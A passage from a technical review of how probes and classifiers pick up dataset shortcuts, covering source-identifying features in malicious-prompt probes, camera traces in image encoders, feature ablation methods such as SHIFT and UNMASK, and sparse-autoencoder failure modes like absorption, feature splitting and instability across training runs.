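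Images carry similar traces. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained networks to identify which dataset an image came from, with accuracy above 80 percent in 16 of 20 combinations of datasets. But Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, show that much of this success can come from image size. Resizing all images to the same dimensions leaves faint marks that depend on the original size. When they gave three trained classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, each classifier assigned at least 746 to DataComp, the dataset where images of that size are most common. A high score from a source classifier therefore doesn't show that the sources differ in content.

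### Removing the source information

Even if activations reveal the source, a probe for malicious prompts may not use that information. Fomin tested this by taking the 16 directions in Llama's raw activations that best distinguished the sources and removing them from every activation x:

x′ = x − UUᵀx

The columns of U are the 16 source directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Removing these directions lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by only 0.02 points on average. Accuracy should have risen if the source had only been misleading the probe. Removing the source directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of email attacks, but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

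The source directions also contained 9.2 percent of the squared length of the probe's weights, compared with an expected 0.4 percent (16/4,096) for random directions. Fomin concludes that information about the source partly overlaps with information about malicious intent. Some overlap is unavoidable with these datasets because recognising harmful requests helps a classifier tell AdvBench from a set of everyday requests. Even a probe that had learned only malicious intent would therefore share directions with a good source classifier. The overlap explains why removing the source directions also removes useful evidence, but it doesn't show that the probe relies on a shortcut.

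Fomin also set the 14 shortcut features on Llama to zero. The average AUC on left-out datasets with both classes fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this to other features carrying the same information, but the 14 features may instead have had little influence on unseen datasets. The experiment doesn't show that these features caused the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim that they did. They do indicate a bias in the collection, because their probe weights depend on which datasets are present.

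Fomin also tried giving small datasets more weight, balancing the types of attack, and training against a source classifier so that the probe's inputs would contain less information about the source, but these remedies did little better. Zeroing the 22 shortcut features on Gemma gave the largest gain of any remedy, 0.7 points of accuracy.

### Biases shared by every source

If every dataset contains the same shortcut, a probe can rely on it and still do well on each left-out dataset. The feature that carries the shortcut will also have high retention, because its weight doesn't depend on any single dataset.

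*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus et al., 2025) reports this problem in question answering. Models trained on the SQuAD dataset tend to use shortcuts, such as picking an answer close to words from the question. The researchers trained models on five other datasets and tested each model on SQuAD questions that the shortcuts could solve and on ones they could not. All five models relied on at least some of the same shortcuts. For two of them, accuracy fell by 15 to 16 percent when the shortcuts didn't work, compared with about 3 percent for a model trained on SQuAD itself.

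Štefánik and colleagues also ranked SQuAD-trained models by how little they relied on shortcuts, and checked whether accuracy on other datasets gave the same ranking. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, accuracy on SQuAD's own validation set scored 0.70, while accuracy on two of the outside datasets scored only 0.25 and 0.09. Data from another source can therefore be worse than an ordinary test set at revealing shortcuts if it shares the training data's biases or has unusual features of its own.

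A probe can do worse on a left-out dataset for reasons other than a shortcut. It can miss a kind of attack because it has never seen one. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, the training data had no dedicated set of harmful requests, and the detection rate for such requests fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. Datasets may also disagree about what counts as malicious, in which case no probe could match the labels in all of them.

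### Camera traces in image encoders

For photographs, the source includes the camera and the software that processed the file. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested how much of this information 47 frozen image networks retain by training linear classifiers on their outputs. They covered the central 95 percent of each image to keep the classifiers from using the subject of the photo. When identifying which of nine makers produced the camera, the classifiers were more than 20 percent accurate for every network trained to match images with captions, and more than 30 percent accurate for some, compared with 11 percent for guessing.

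The traces also affect which images a network represents as similar. In one version of CLIP, a widely used network of this type, 70 percent of a photo's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other). No part of these photos was covered, so differences between what people photograph with phones and with other cameras may explain some of this figure. Ramos and colleagues also photographed 730 scenes with both types of camera, which lets researchers compare the cameras on the same scene.

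Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, trace this sensitivity to correlations in the networks' training data. For example, in a large set of captioned web images, football photos tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. To test whether such correlations matter, the researchers recompressed the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos, varying how strongly the JPEG settings correlated with the type of object. Networks trained on stronger correlations retained more information about the settings. They also retained more information about the camera maker, although the researchers had changed only the compression. When the correlations were strong, the networks became worse at recognising objects in the original images.

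A linear probe trained on such a network can learn to detect the camera whenever the camera predicts the label. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* describes a possible case in which a hospital uses one X-ray machine only on its COVID-19 ward, so a classifier can learn to recognise the machine instead of the disease. Holding out all of that hospital's data for testing would expose the problem, unless the other hospitals also reserved a machine of the same type for COVID-19 patients.

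## Removing suspected features and changing the input

When a probe scores lower on data from a new source, researchers can't tell from the drop alone which cue caused it. To test a suspected cue, they can change a feature's value or edit the input text or image, then measure the effect on the output.

### Three interventions on a probe

Setting a feature to zero while keeping the probe's weights fixed tests whether this probe uses the feature. For an SAE probe the arithmetic is simple. Its score is Σ wᵢzᵢ + b, so zeroing feature i lowers the score by exactly wᵢzᵢ. The gap between the average scores of the two classes also splits up by feature:

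gap = Σ wᵢ(m₁ᵢ − m₀ᵢ)

Here m₁ᵢ and m₀ᵢ are the feature's means in the positive and negative classes. A feature with a weight of 0.5 and means of 3 and 1 contributes 1 to the gap. This sum misses features that help only by cancelling irrelevant variation, so recomputing the AUC after each ablation is also worthwhile. For a raw-activation probe with weights u, subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activation, where dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, lowers the score by zᵢ(u·dᵢ).

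The effect of zeroing a feature depends on the test examples. Suppose a probe for code relies on a feature for Spanish. Zeroing that feature will lower accuracy on Spanish code and English prose, which only confirms that the feature was useful there. If accuracy rises on English code and Spanish prose, the feature was causing errors on those examples.

Zero can also be an unnatural value for a feature. If a feature lies between 4 and 6 on every text, zeroing it shifts all the scores by a similar amount. This may push every text to the same side of the cut-off while barely changing how the texts rank. Mean ablation avoids this by replacing the feature's value with its average over the data.

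Zeroing a feature and then retraining the probe tests whether other features carry the same information. For example, if two features both fire on Spanish and an L1 probe uses only the first, zeroing that feature makes the fixed probe fail. A retrained probe switches to the second and scores as well as before. This recovery shows that the remaining features can separate the classes, but the new probe might be using either a copy of the shortcut or the intended concept. Examples where the shortcut and the label disagree can distinguish these cases. Bricken and colleagues retrained their probe after zeroing a formatting feature, and Fomin suspected copies of the shortcut when zeroing 14 features barely changed the AUC on left-out datasets.

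The third intervention edits the cue in the input, for example by trimming the endings of the human and AI texts. This tests the whole path from the text to the score, so it works even if the cue reaches the probe through many small features. It requires no SAE, but it doesn't show which features carry the cue.

### Ablation inside the model

Zeroing a probe's input does not affect the language model. To test whether the model itself uses a feature, the researcher has to change the activation partway through the model's computation, let the later layers run, and measure the model's output.

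Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction would disturb the model even before any ablation, because the reconstruction is imperfect. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds the reconstruction error back, so that only the chosen feature changes. In the paper's example, m is the log-probability of "are" as the next word minus that of "is". The effect of a feature is the change in m when the model reads "The teacher" but the feature takes the value it has on "The teachers". A large effect means the feature influences the model's choice of verb.

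Running the model once per feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects with a linear approximation:

effect ≈ (∂m/∂zᵢ) × (new value − old value)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. The estimate is too low in the earliest layers, so their experiments used gradients combined from ten points between the two values.

On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. This comparison overstates the advantage of SAEs, because some of the components are reconstruction errors, each of which is a whole vector that can't be interpreted. Still, ablating only a few components removed the model's ability to do the task, which is direct evidence that the model used them.

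OpenAI describes a similar search on its alignment blog. The method compares completions of the same opening that do and don't show a given behaviour, and selects the features whose estimated effects differ most. Because these estimates are approximate, it then steers the model along those features' directions and grades the new completions. A further control is to steer by the same amount along other features' directions, since any large enough change to an activation can disrupt a model.

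### SHIFT: a person chooses which features to remove

Marks and colleagues repaired a biased classifier with an ablation method they call SHIFT. Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

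The researchers trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M and estimated the effect of every SAE feature on the probe's loss, including features in earlier layers. This left 67 features to inspect. For each one, they read the general web text that activated it most strongly and checked which next words became more or less likely when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted words associated with women, and set these to zero. They needed no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors.

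| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features removed, chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

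Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50 percent means no dependence on gender. Together, the first two columns show where the improvement came from. A correct answer about profession also matches gender for male professors and female nurses, but not for female professors and male nurses. The original probe must therefore have been right about 99 percent of the time on the first two groups and 24.5 percent on the other two. After the ablation, these figures were 92.5 and 84.5 percent, so removing the features lowered accuracy somewhat on the first two groups and raised it far more on the other two.

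Retraining used the same biased biographies, so the probe could have used gender again through other features. It scored 52 percent on gender, which shows that it hardly used it. A likely reason is that probes tend to rely on whichever cue changes the activations more, and gender was no longer that cue after the ablation.

Removing the features that people chose gave the same overall accuracy as removing those chosen with gender labels, and higher accuracy on the worst-performing group. The researchers also tried to judge neurons this way, but gave up because they found almost none of them interpretable. They had built the biased dataset themselves and knew that gender was the unwanted cue, so the experiment shows that people can sort features when they know what to look for, which is easier than noticing a bias nobody suspects.

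### Deleting gendered words

The biographies were an easy test. Ten of the 55 features belong to the SAE directly after the embedding layer. The model represents each token there without context, so these features can only detect particular tokens, such as "she". Ablating these ten alone gives 85.6 percent accuracy and 72.3 percent in the worst group, close to the results for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gives 84 percent accuracy and 58.5 percent in the worst group.

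Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and training an ordinary probe on layer 1 works about as well as SHIFT with retraining, without any ablation. The probe reaches 93.7 percent accuracy overall and 89.2 percent in the worst group. The choice of layer matters, since the same procedure reaches only 86.5 percent accuracy at layer 4, the layer used for SHIFT. With another model, a probe on the averaged embeddings alone reaches 92.7 percent after the deletion.

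SHIFT worked as intended, but deleting a short list of words worked equally well. SHIFT might still work on biases that no such list can capture, but the biographies can't settle whether it would. If it succeeded mainly because it amounted to deleting words, it may fail wherever deleting words fails. Removing the 45 features from later layers still raised accuracy by about 22 points, which is weak evidence against this explanation.

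Unlike deleting words, which requires knowing which words to delete, SHIFT can reveal a cue nobody had in mind. On these biographies, though, checking the largest weights of a word-count classifier would probably have revealed "she" and "he" as cues too.

### Muting the features most correlated with a shortcut

If some examples have labels for the shortcut, researchers can find the suspected features without interpreting them. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of fine-tuned image classifiers. On a small set of annotated images, they computed each feature's correlation with the shortcut label (1 if present, 0 if absent). They set the 1 percent of features with the highest correlations to zero, decoded the rest, and passed the result to the classifier's unchanged final layer.

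One of their datasets consists of photographs of skin lesions. Coloured bandages appear in half of the benign images but only 0.5 percent of the malignant ones, so the worst group is malignant lesions with bandages. The other is Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Ahsan and colleagues compared muting with two simpler methods that use the same annotations. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the final layer on balanced groups, and subsampling trains on groups cut to equal size. With 25 annotated images per group, worst-group accuracy was:

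| Data and network | Original (%) | Muting (%) | Reweighting (%) | Subsampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

Muting improved all four classifiers, but it did worse than both simpler methods for AlexNet on Waterbirds. The simpler methods also benefited more from additional annotations. With 200 annotations per group, reweighting reached 73.0 percent for ResNet50 on skin lesions, while muting stayed at 74.8 percent. Choosing which features to mute takes few examples, but how much muting can help depends on how cleanly the SAE separates the shortcut from everything else.

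The correlations need to be computed on examples in which the shortcut and the label are unrelated. In the original Waterbirds training set they match 95 percent of the time, so a feature that detects waterbirds also correlates strongly with water, and muting features by that correlation could remove it. Balancing the groups prevents this, as does taking all the annotated images from one class. For ResNet50 on skin lesions, using only benign images worked almost as well as balanced groups (74.3 percent).

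For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, accuracy stayed roughly flat until more than 70 percent of the features were set to zero. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcut and core features are well separated. It could also mean that most features had little influence on the classification, and setting random features to zero would help to check this.

### Pruning by a language model's judgement

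Kantamneni and colleagues automated the human step to test whether shortcuts explained why SAE probes did badly on shifted test data, such as prompts translated into French. For each of three tasks, they took the eight features with the largest mean differences, had one language model describe them, and had another (OpenAI's o1) rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. They then fitted probes on the top-ranked feature, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

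Cutting the list from eight features to one raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a logical entailment task. For deciding whether a historical figure was a politician, the paper reports that the AUC increased by 0.077 after pruning, but concludes that the task needs all eight features. That conclusion makes sense only if the AUC fell, so "increases" is probably a mistake for "decreases".

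Even when removing features helped, the gain was much smaller than the drop caused by the shift. The AUC of the best "living room" feature, which doesn't fire on the French phrase, fell from 0.99 on the original prompts to 0.64 on the shifted ones, and removing other features can't reverse that fall.

### A benchmark built on SHIFT

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) adapts SHIFT into a benchmark for comparing SAEs, called Spurious Correlation Removal. If an SAE gives gender its own features, removing them should leave the evidence about profession intact, so a more successful repair of the classifier might indicate a better SAE.

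The benchmark trains a biased probe, as in SHIFT, on biographies or on Amazon reviews in which product category and star rating coincide. It ranks features by the size of their contribution to a probe's score:

contribution = (dᵢ·u)(m₁ᵢ − m₀ᵢ)

This is the feature's share of the gap between the class means, with dᵢ·u in place of the SAE probe's weight. In one version, the ranking uses the biased probe, and a language model filters out features related to the intended label. In a faster version, the ranking uses a separate probe trained to detect the unwanted cue, and no language model is necessary. The benchmark then sets the top N features to zero and computes

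score = (A_ablated − A_biased)/(A_balanced − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on balanced data, and A_balanced belongs to a probe trained on the intended label without the bias. Applied to the SHIFT results above, the formula gives (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the score separated older SAE designs from newer ones and, on average, rose during training. The language model's judgements agreed only moderately with the researchers' own (0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This had little effect on the ranking of SAEs, since scores with and without the filter had a correlation of 0.81.

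*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found the benchmark much less reliable. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 features, and added a perfect dictionary that contained 4,096 of the true directions and always returned their exact values. With the standard setting of ten ablated features, the benchmark ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The rank correlation between scores and true quality also changed with the number of ablated features, from 0.65 with ten to −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score lower.

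Chanin followed four SAEs through training on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B. With ten features ablated, the score fell during training for two of them. The score is also noisy. In tests of one SAE with different random seeds, the average score was only 0.17, and differences below about 0.03 were too small to trust.

The perfect dictionary may rank low because the benchmark always removes a fixed number of features. If it removes ten and a single feature carries the whole cue, the other nine removals delete other information. A worse SAE that spreads the cue over ten features would be penalized less.

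Chanin recommends against using the benchmark to compare SAEs. A successful repair is therefore poor evidence that the SAE found the model's true features, although the repair did make the biography classifier more accurate on balanced data. The most reliable measure in the audit was the accuracy of SAE probes on the 113 datasets collected by Kantamneni and colleagues.

### Editing the cue in a text

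Editing the input doesn't depend on the quality of any SAE, but the edit has to remove the cue without changing the correct label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes cues, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. The method uses this code to count how often each cue occurs with each label, and keeps the cues whose association with a label also holds in a second part of the data.

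The next step checks examples where the cue is present but the label is not the one it usually accompanies. If the classifier still predicts the usual label more often than it does without the cue, it may be relying on the cue. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the cue and keep the meaning. The code confirms that the cue is gone, and a second language model confirms that the label still holds. Failed rewrites go back with feedback. For each accepted pair, the measured effect is

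Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the one associated with the cue. The classifier counts as using the cue if Δp is reliably negative and its average is below −0.03.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, fine-tuned on MultiNLI to decide how two sentences relate. BERT used nine of ten cues associated with a label, and RoBERTa used six. These included overlap in wording between the two sentences, which predicts that the second follows from the first. Another cue combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction label were ten times as high when this cue was present, but neither model relied on it, so a strong association in the data was not enough to predict what a model had learned.

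The test found no shortcuts in film reviews. The method could test five cues in one collection and eight in another, all of them words associated with positive or negative reviews, and removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. BERT may still use such words, because an edit that removes "wonderful" but keeps the review positive has to express the praise in other words, which the classifier can use instead. The result shows that BERT did not depend on those particular words apart from their meaning, which is what a test for shortcuts should establish.

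In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. A rewrite can still alter length, tone or word order along with the cue. Rewriting the same texts while keeping the cue would show how much rewriting alone changes the predictions. When several cues occur in one text, the method usually removes them together, so Δp can overstate the effect of each one. The method misses cues such as topic or style, which are hard to express in a line of code.

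The same code can sort training examples into groups that are used to repair a model. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the method found ten cues. Six contained words for demographic identities, while others included derogatory language and frequent second-person pronouns. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on groups balanced using the nine cues that passed a stricter test. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of label and identity rose from 59.0 to 71.8 percent, compared with 70.1 percent in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. Erasing the cues' directions from BERT's activations was less successful, and on MultiNLI it lowered ordinary accuracy by about 15 points.

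### Editing the cue in an image

Changing one property of a photograph is harder than deleting a word. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use SAE features to make such changes. They train a decoder that turns a frozen image network's representation back into an image. To edit a photograph, they compute its representation, move one feature to its lowest or highest value in a validation set, and decode the result. They then run the classifier under test on the new image. If the prediction flips, and a second pass through the SAE confirms that the feature moved as intended, the edit counts as a verified flip. Ranking features by verified flips shows which ones the classifier responds to.

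In one test, Bender and colleagues used a linear probe that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats. Fireboats often spray jets of water, and earlier work had found that classifiers use the jets as a shortcut. The researchers strengthened this shortcut by filtering the training images with the SAE's water-jet feature. The probe still averaged 95.5 percent accuracy across the four combinations of boat type and presence or absence of jets, so its accuracy alone would have given little reason to suspect a shortcut.

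The water-jet feature ranked first. A linear approximation of the probe predicted that 444 edits to this feature would flip the prediction, but only 109 did so once decoded, and 92 passed the second check. Another feature, automatically named "hertfordshire", had 309 predicted flips, of which four were verified. Estimated effects can therefore differ greatly from what a classifier does with a real image. But this was an easy case for the method, because the researchers had planted the shortcut with the same feature that they later recovered.

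To repair the probe, the researchers marked three features as shortcuts: the water jet, a spray of fireworks and "hertfordshire". They added images edited along these features, kept the original labels, and retrained the probe. Average accuracy across the groups rose to 98.1 percent. Most of the gain came from images without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4 to 98.1 percent.

When the task was to tell freight cars from passenger cars, with no planted shortcut, the method pointed to railway tracks. The evidence here is weaker. Edits to the tracks feature often rearranged the whole scene, sometimes leaving no railway car at all, so a changed prediction can't be attributed to the tracks alone. The repair raised average group accuracy from 96.4 to 97.2 percent, and the original probe had misclassified only two of the 45 test images with tracks.

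Bender and colleagues also compared training on edited images with a simpler repair, which removes the unwanted direction from the representation and retrains the probe. On portraits where blond hair correlated with gender, removing the direction eliminated 22.6 percent of the error, and training on edited images eliminated 70.6 percent. On synthetic squares whose brightness correlated with that of the background, the figures were 53.4 and 84.7 percent. Each comparison was run only once, and the directions came from annotated concepts instead of an SAE. The researchers attribute the difference to the network storing a concept in several overlapping directions. A retrained probe can recover the shortcut from the directions that remain, whereas edited images give the probe examples in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label.

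## Errors that come from the sparse autoencoder itself

Comparing features between classes works only if the SAE has features for the important cues and those features respond to what they seem to respond to. Because either condition can fail, an SAE's dictionary (its list of features and their directions) can hide a bias in the dataset or suggest one that isn't there.

### Cues left in the reconstruction error

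An audit of features will miss any cue that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the reconstruction error alone, and it did well. This doesn't show that the features had missed anything, because the L1 penalty may have left part of every active feature in the error. If a feature's value should be 5 and the SAE outputs 4, the error contains the feature's direction with a weight of 1, and a probe can read the cue from that.

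A researcher can check whether the error contains information that the features lack by training a probe on all the features and the error together. Suppose a probe on the features alone has an AUC of 0.85 and a probe on the error alone has an AUC of 0.84. If the combined probe reaches only 0.86, the error mostly repeats what the features contain. If it reaches 0.95, the features lack something that helps predict the label, and the texts that the error probe scores highest may show what it is.

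Cues that were rare in the SAE's training data are especially likely to be left in the reconstruction error. Suppose a cue adds a vector of length 10 to the activation on one token in 100,000. Ignoring it adds an average squared error of 100/100,000, or 0.001, per token. Ignoring an equally large cue on one token in 100 adds 1. Training therefore favours representing the common cue, even if the rare one appears in half of the positive texts in the audited dataset.

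Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred thousands of times as often as others. They gave each of four SAE designs 3,200 features and the correct average number of active features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the directions and the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. The directions occurred independently, which isn't true of real text, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. Adding text from the dataset to the SAE's training data, as Bricken and colleagues did with biology text, makes the dataset's cues less rare.

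### One cue split over several features

A wide SAE often splits a broad cue across several narrow features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L".

Splitting can hide a bias because it shrinks every feature's class shift. Suppose 80 percent of positive texts and 20 percent of negative ones contain lists. A single feature for lists would have one of the largest shifts in the dataset. If the SAE instead has ten features for ten kinds of list, all equally common and never in the same text, each fires on 8 percent of positive texts and 2 percent of negative ones. With the same value whenever a feature fires, the measures are:

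| Measure | One feature for all lists | Each of ten narrower features |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in firing rates | 60 points | 6 points |
| Cohen's d | 1.50 | 0.28 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Ratio of firing rates | 4 | 4 |

With 500 texts per class, a 6-point difference has a p-value of about 0.00001, which narrowly fails a Bonferroni cut-off for 10,000 features. An unrelated feature with a 10-point difference would rank above all ten features that share the cue. Splitting the cue leaves only the ratio unchanged. But a probe that uses all ten features can add them up and reach an AUC of 0.80 again, so a probe that scores much higher than any of its features is a reason to look for a split cue.

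Chanin and colleagues detected splits by adding features to a probe one at a time and counting a feature as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In an audit, such a rise could also mean that the new feature detects a second cue, so someone has to read the texts on which both features fire. Another way to recombine a split cue is to group features with similar descriptions or directions before measuring the shift.

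### Absorption by a more specific feature

Absorption is harder to notice because the main feature appears to cover its whole class. In another SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a feature that fired on most words starting with "s" but not on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction had about a fifth of the main feature's alignment with the "starts with S" direction, but its value was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation. When the researchers removed this component from the "short" feature, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

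The sparsity penalty can cause a feature to stay at zero on a word that has the property the feature represents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1, and the activation for a short word starting with S is their sum. Representing the word with two separate features, each with a value of 1, gives an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions can rebuild the same activation with a value of √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. This solution requires the "starts with S" feature to stay at zero on that word.

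Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with artificial data. An SAE with four features learned four known directions perfectly when the directions occurred independently. When direction A occurred only alongside direction B, the feature for A absorbed part of B, and the feature for B stopped firing whenever both were present. Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

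Absorption can make a bias appear where none exists, as well as hide a real one. Suppose 60 percent of the texts in both classes contain lists, but half of the lists in the positive class are recipes, and a feature for recipes has absorbed the list direction. The list feature then fires on 60 percent of negative texts and only 30 percent of positive ones, a 30-point shift even though lists are equally common in both classes. Zeroing the list feature would also leave some information about lists in the probe's inputs, because the recipe feature still carries it.

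Counting the lists directly would expose the mistake. If a cue is hard to count, a probe trained on raw activations can detect it instead. The texts where the probe finds the cue but the feature stays at zero show what the feature misses. Chanin and colleagues began their search by looking for such texts.

### Features that are narrower or broader than their names

The "living room" feature that failed on French prompts is described as detecting mentions of living rooms, which is accurate for English text but too broad in general. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any of the translations. In an audit, such a feature could make one class seem to mention living rooms more often when it just has more English text.

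Not every SAE probe fails this way. Bricken and colleagues translated a set of biology questions into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some in base64, which represents text as letters, digits and symbols. On these questions, their SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the raw-activation probe. The SAE had been trained on a lot of biology text, and the probe could combine many features. A probe can generalise well even if some of its features are tied to one language, so testing the probe on translations doesn't replace testing the individual features.

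A feature can also mix two concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that this happens when the SAE uses the wrong number of active features. They built activations from five known directions, with an average of two present at a time. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five correctly. With an average of 1.8, the features for four of the directions also included part of the fifth, which tended to occur with each of them. When the fifth direction instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the four features included a negative part of it.

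An SAE with too few active features can lower its reconstruction error by mixing concepts that often occur together. If it can activate only one feature for two such concepts, including some of the second concept in that feature's direction gives a better guess on average. In a larger test with 50 known directions, about 11 were present at a time, but the SAE could use only five. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary with exactly the right directions had 4.88 under the same limit, so the lower error in this test was a sign of worse features.

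If a topic and a style of formatting often occur together in the SAE's training data, a feature named after the topic may carry some of the formatting too. Ablating it would then change both. To find a better setting, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compute how similar the decoder directions are to one another:

c = the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of features i and j

Mixing makes directions more alike, so c should be lowest near the correct number of active features. This held in their artificial tests, and in Gemma-2-2B the number of active features that c indicated also gave the best sparse probes. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too few active features. This fits the result on the 113 datasets, where SAEs with more active features gave better probes. Researchers using a public collection of SAEs with several sparsity levels can compute c for each SAE without training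 anything.

Even a clean feature can have a wrong description. A language model described the feature for Italy as names of researchers and scientific authors, possibly because it fired most strongly on author lists with Italian surnames. Automatic scores may not catch this mistake. In the version used by Korznikov and colleagues, a language model describes a feature from up to 15 texts, and a second model uses the description to guess whether the feature fires on 100 others. Half of these are random texts on which it doesn't fire. Few random texts list researchers, so the wrong description could still score well. Author lists without Italian names would be a better test of the description.

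### Dictionaries that change from one training run to the next

SAEs trained from different random starting weights can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 percent of the features were shared between seeds. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

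Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the effect of the amount of training data. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. To count as shared, two features had to be each other's match by both encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine above 0.7 for each. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

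| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK SAE (%) | Shared features, ReLU SAE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2 | 28.4 |
| 25 million | 16.9 | 41.1 |
| 50 million | 28.9 | 47.3 |

BatchTopK limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of on each token. Sparse-probing accuracy stayed close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million tokens even with less training data, and smaller amounts sometimes gave better scores. A good probe therefore doesn't show that its features would reappear in another SAE. Weak matches between features can also be misleading. For example, the closest counterpart to one feature about medical topics was a feature for mathematical expressions, code and formatting.

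An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that many individual features don't recur across SAEs, but the small subspaces they span often do. For example, two SAEs can describe the same plane using different pairs of directions.

They also found that features that recur across SAEs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next word, while unstable features respond mainly to rare surface forms of text. This is troubling for audits because many shortcuts are rare surface forms, such as a fixed closing phrase or an unusual character. The features most useful for finding a shortcut may therefore be among those least likely to appear in a second SAE. If one SAE reveals a cue and another doesn't, the researcher should count how often the cue appears in the texts before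 dismissing it.

SAEs of different designs can also miss different concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each design makes assumptions about how concepts are arranged. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary. If Korean, English and Spanish text lie in that order along a direction, no single ReLU feature based on that direction can fire on English alone. TopK features can have more complicated boundaries, but a TopK SAE uses the same number of features on every input, although some concepts need more than others. In experiments with artificial data and small language and image models, SAEs did poorly on concepts that didn't fit their assumptions. A second SAE of a different design may therefore reveal cues that another SAE of the first design would miss.

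### Random dictionaries and sparse-probing scores

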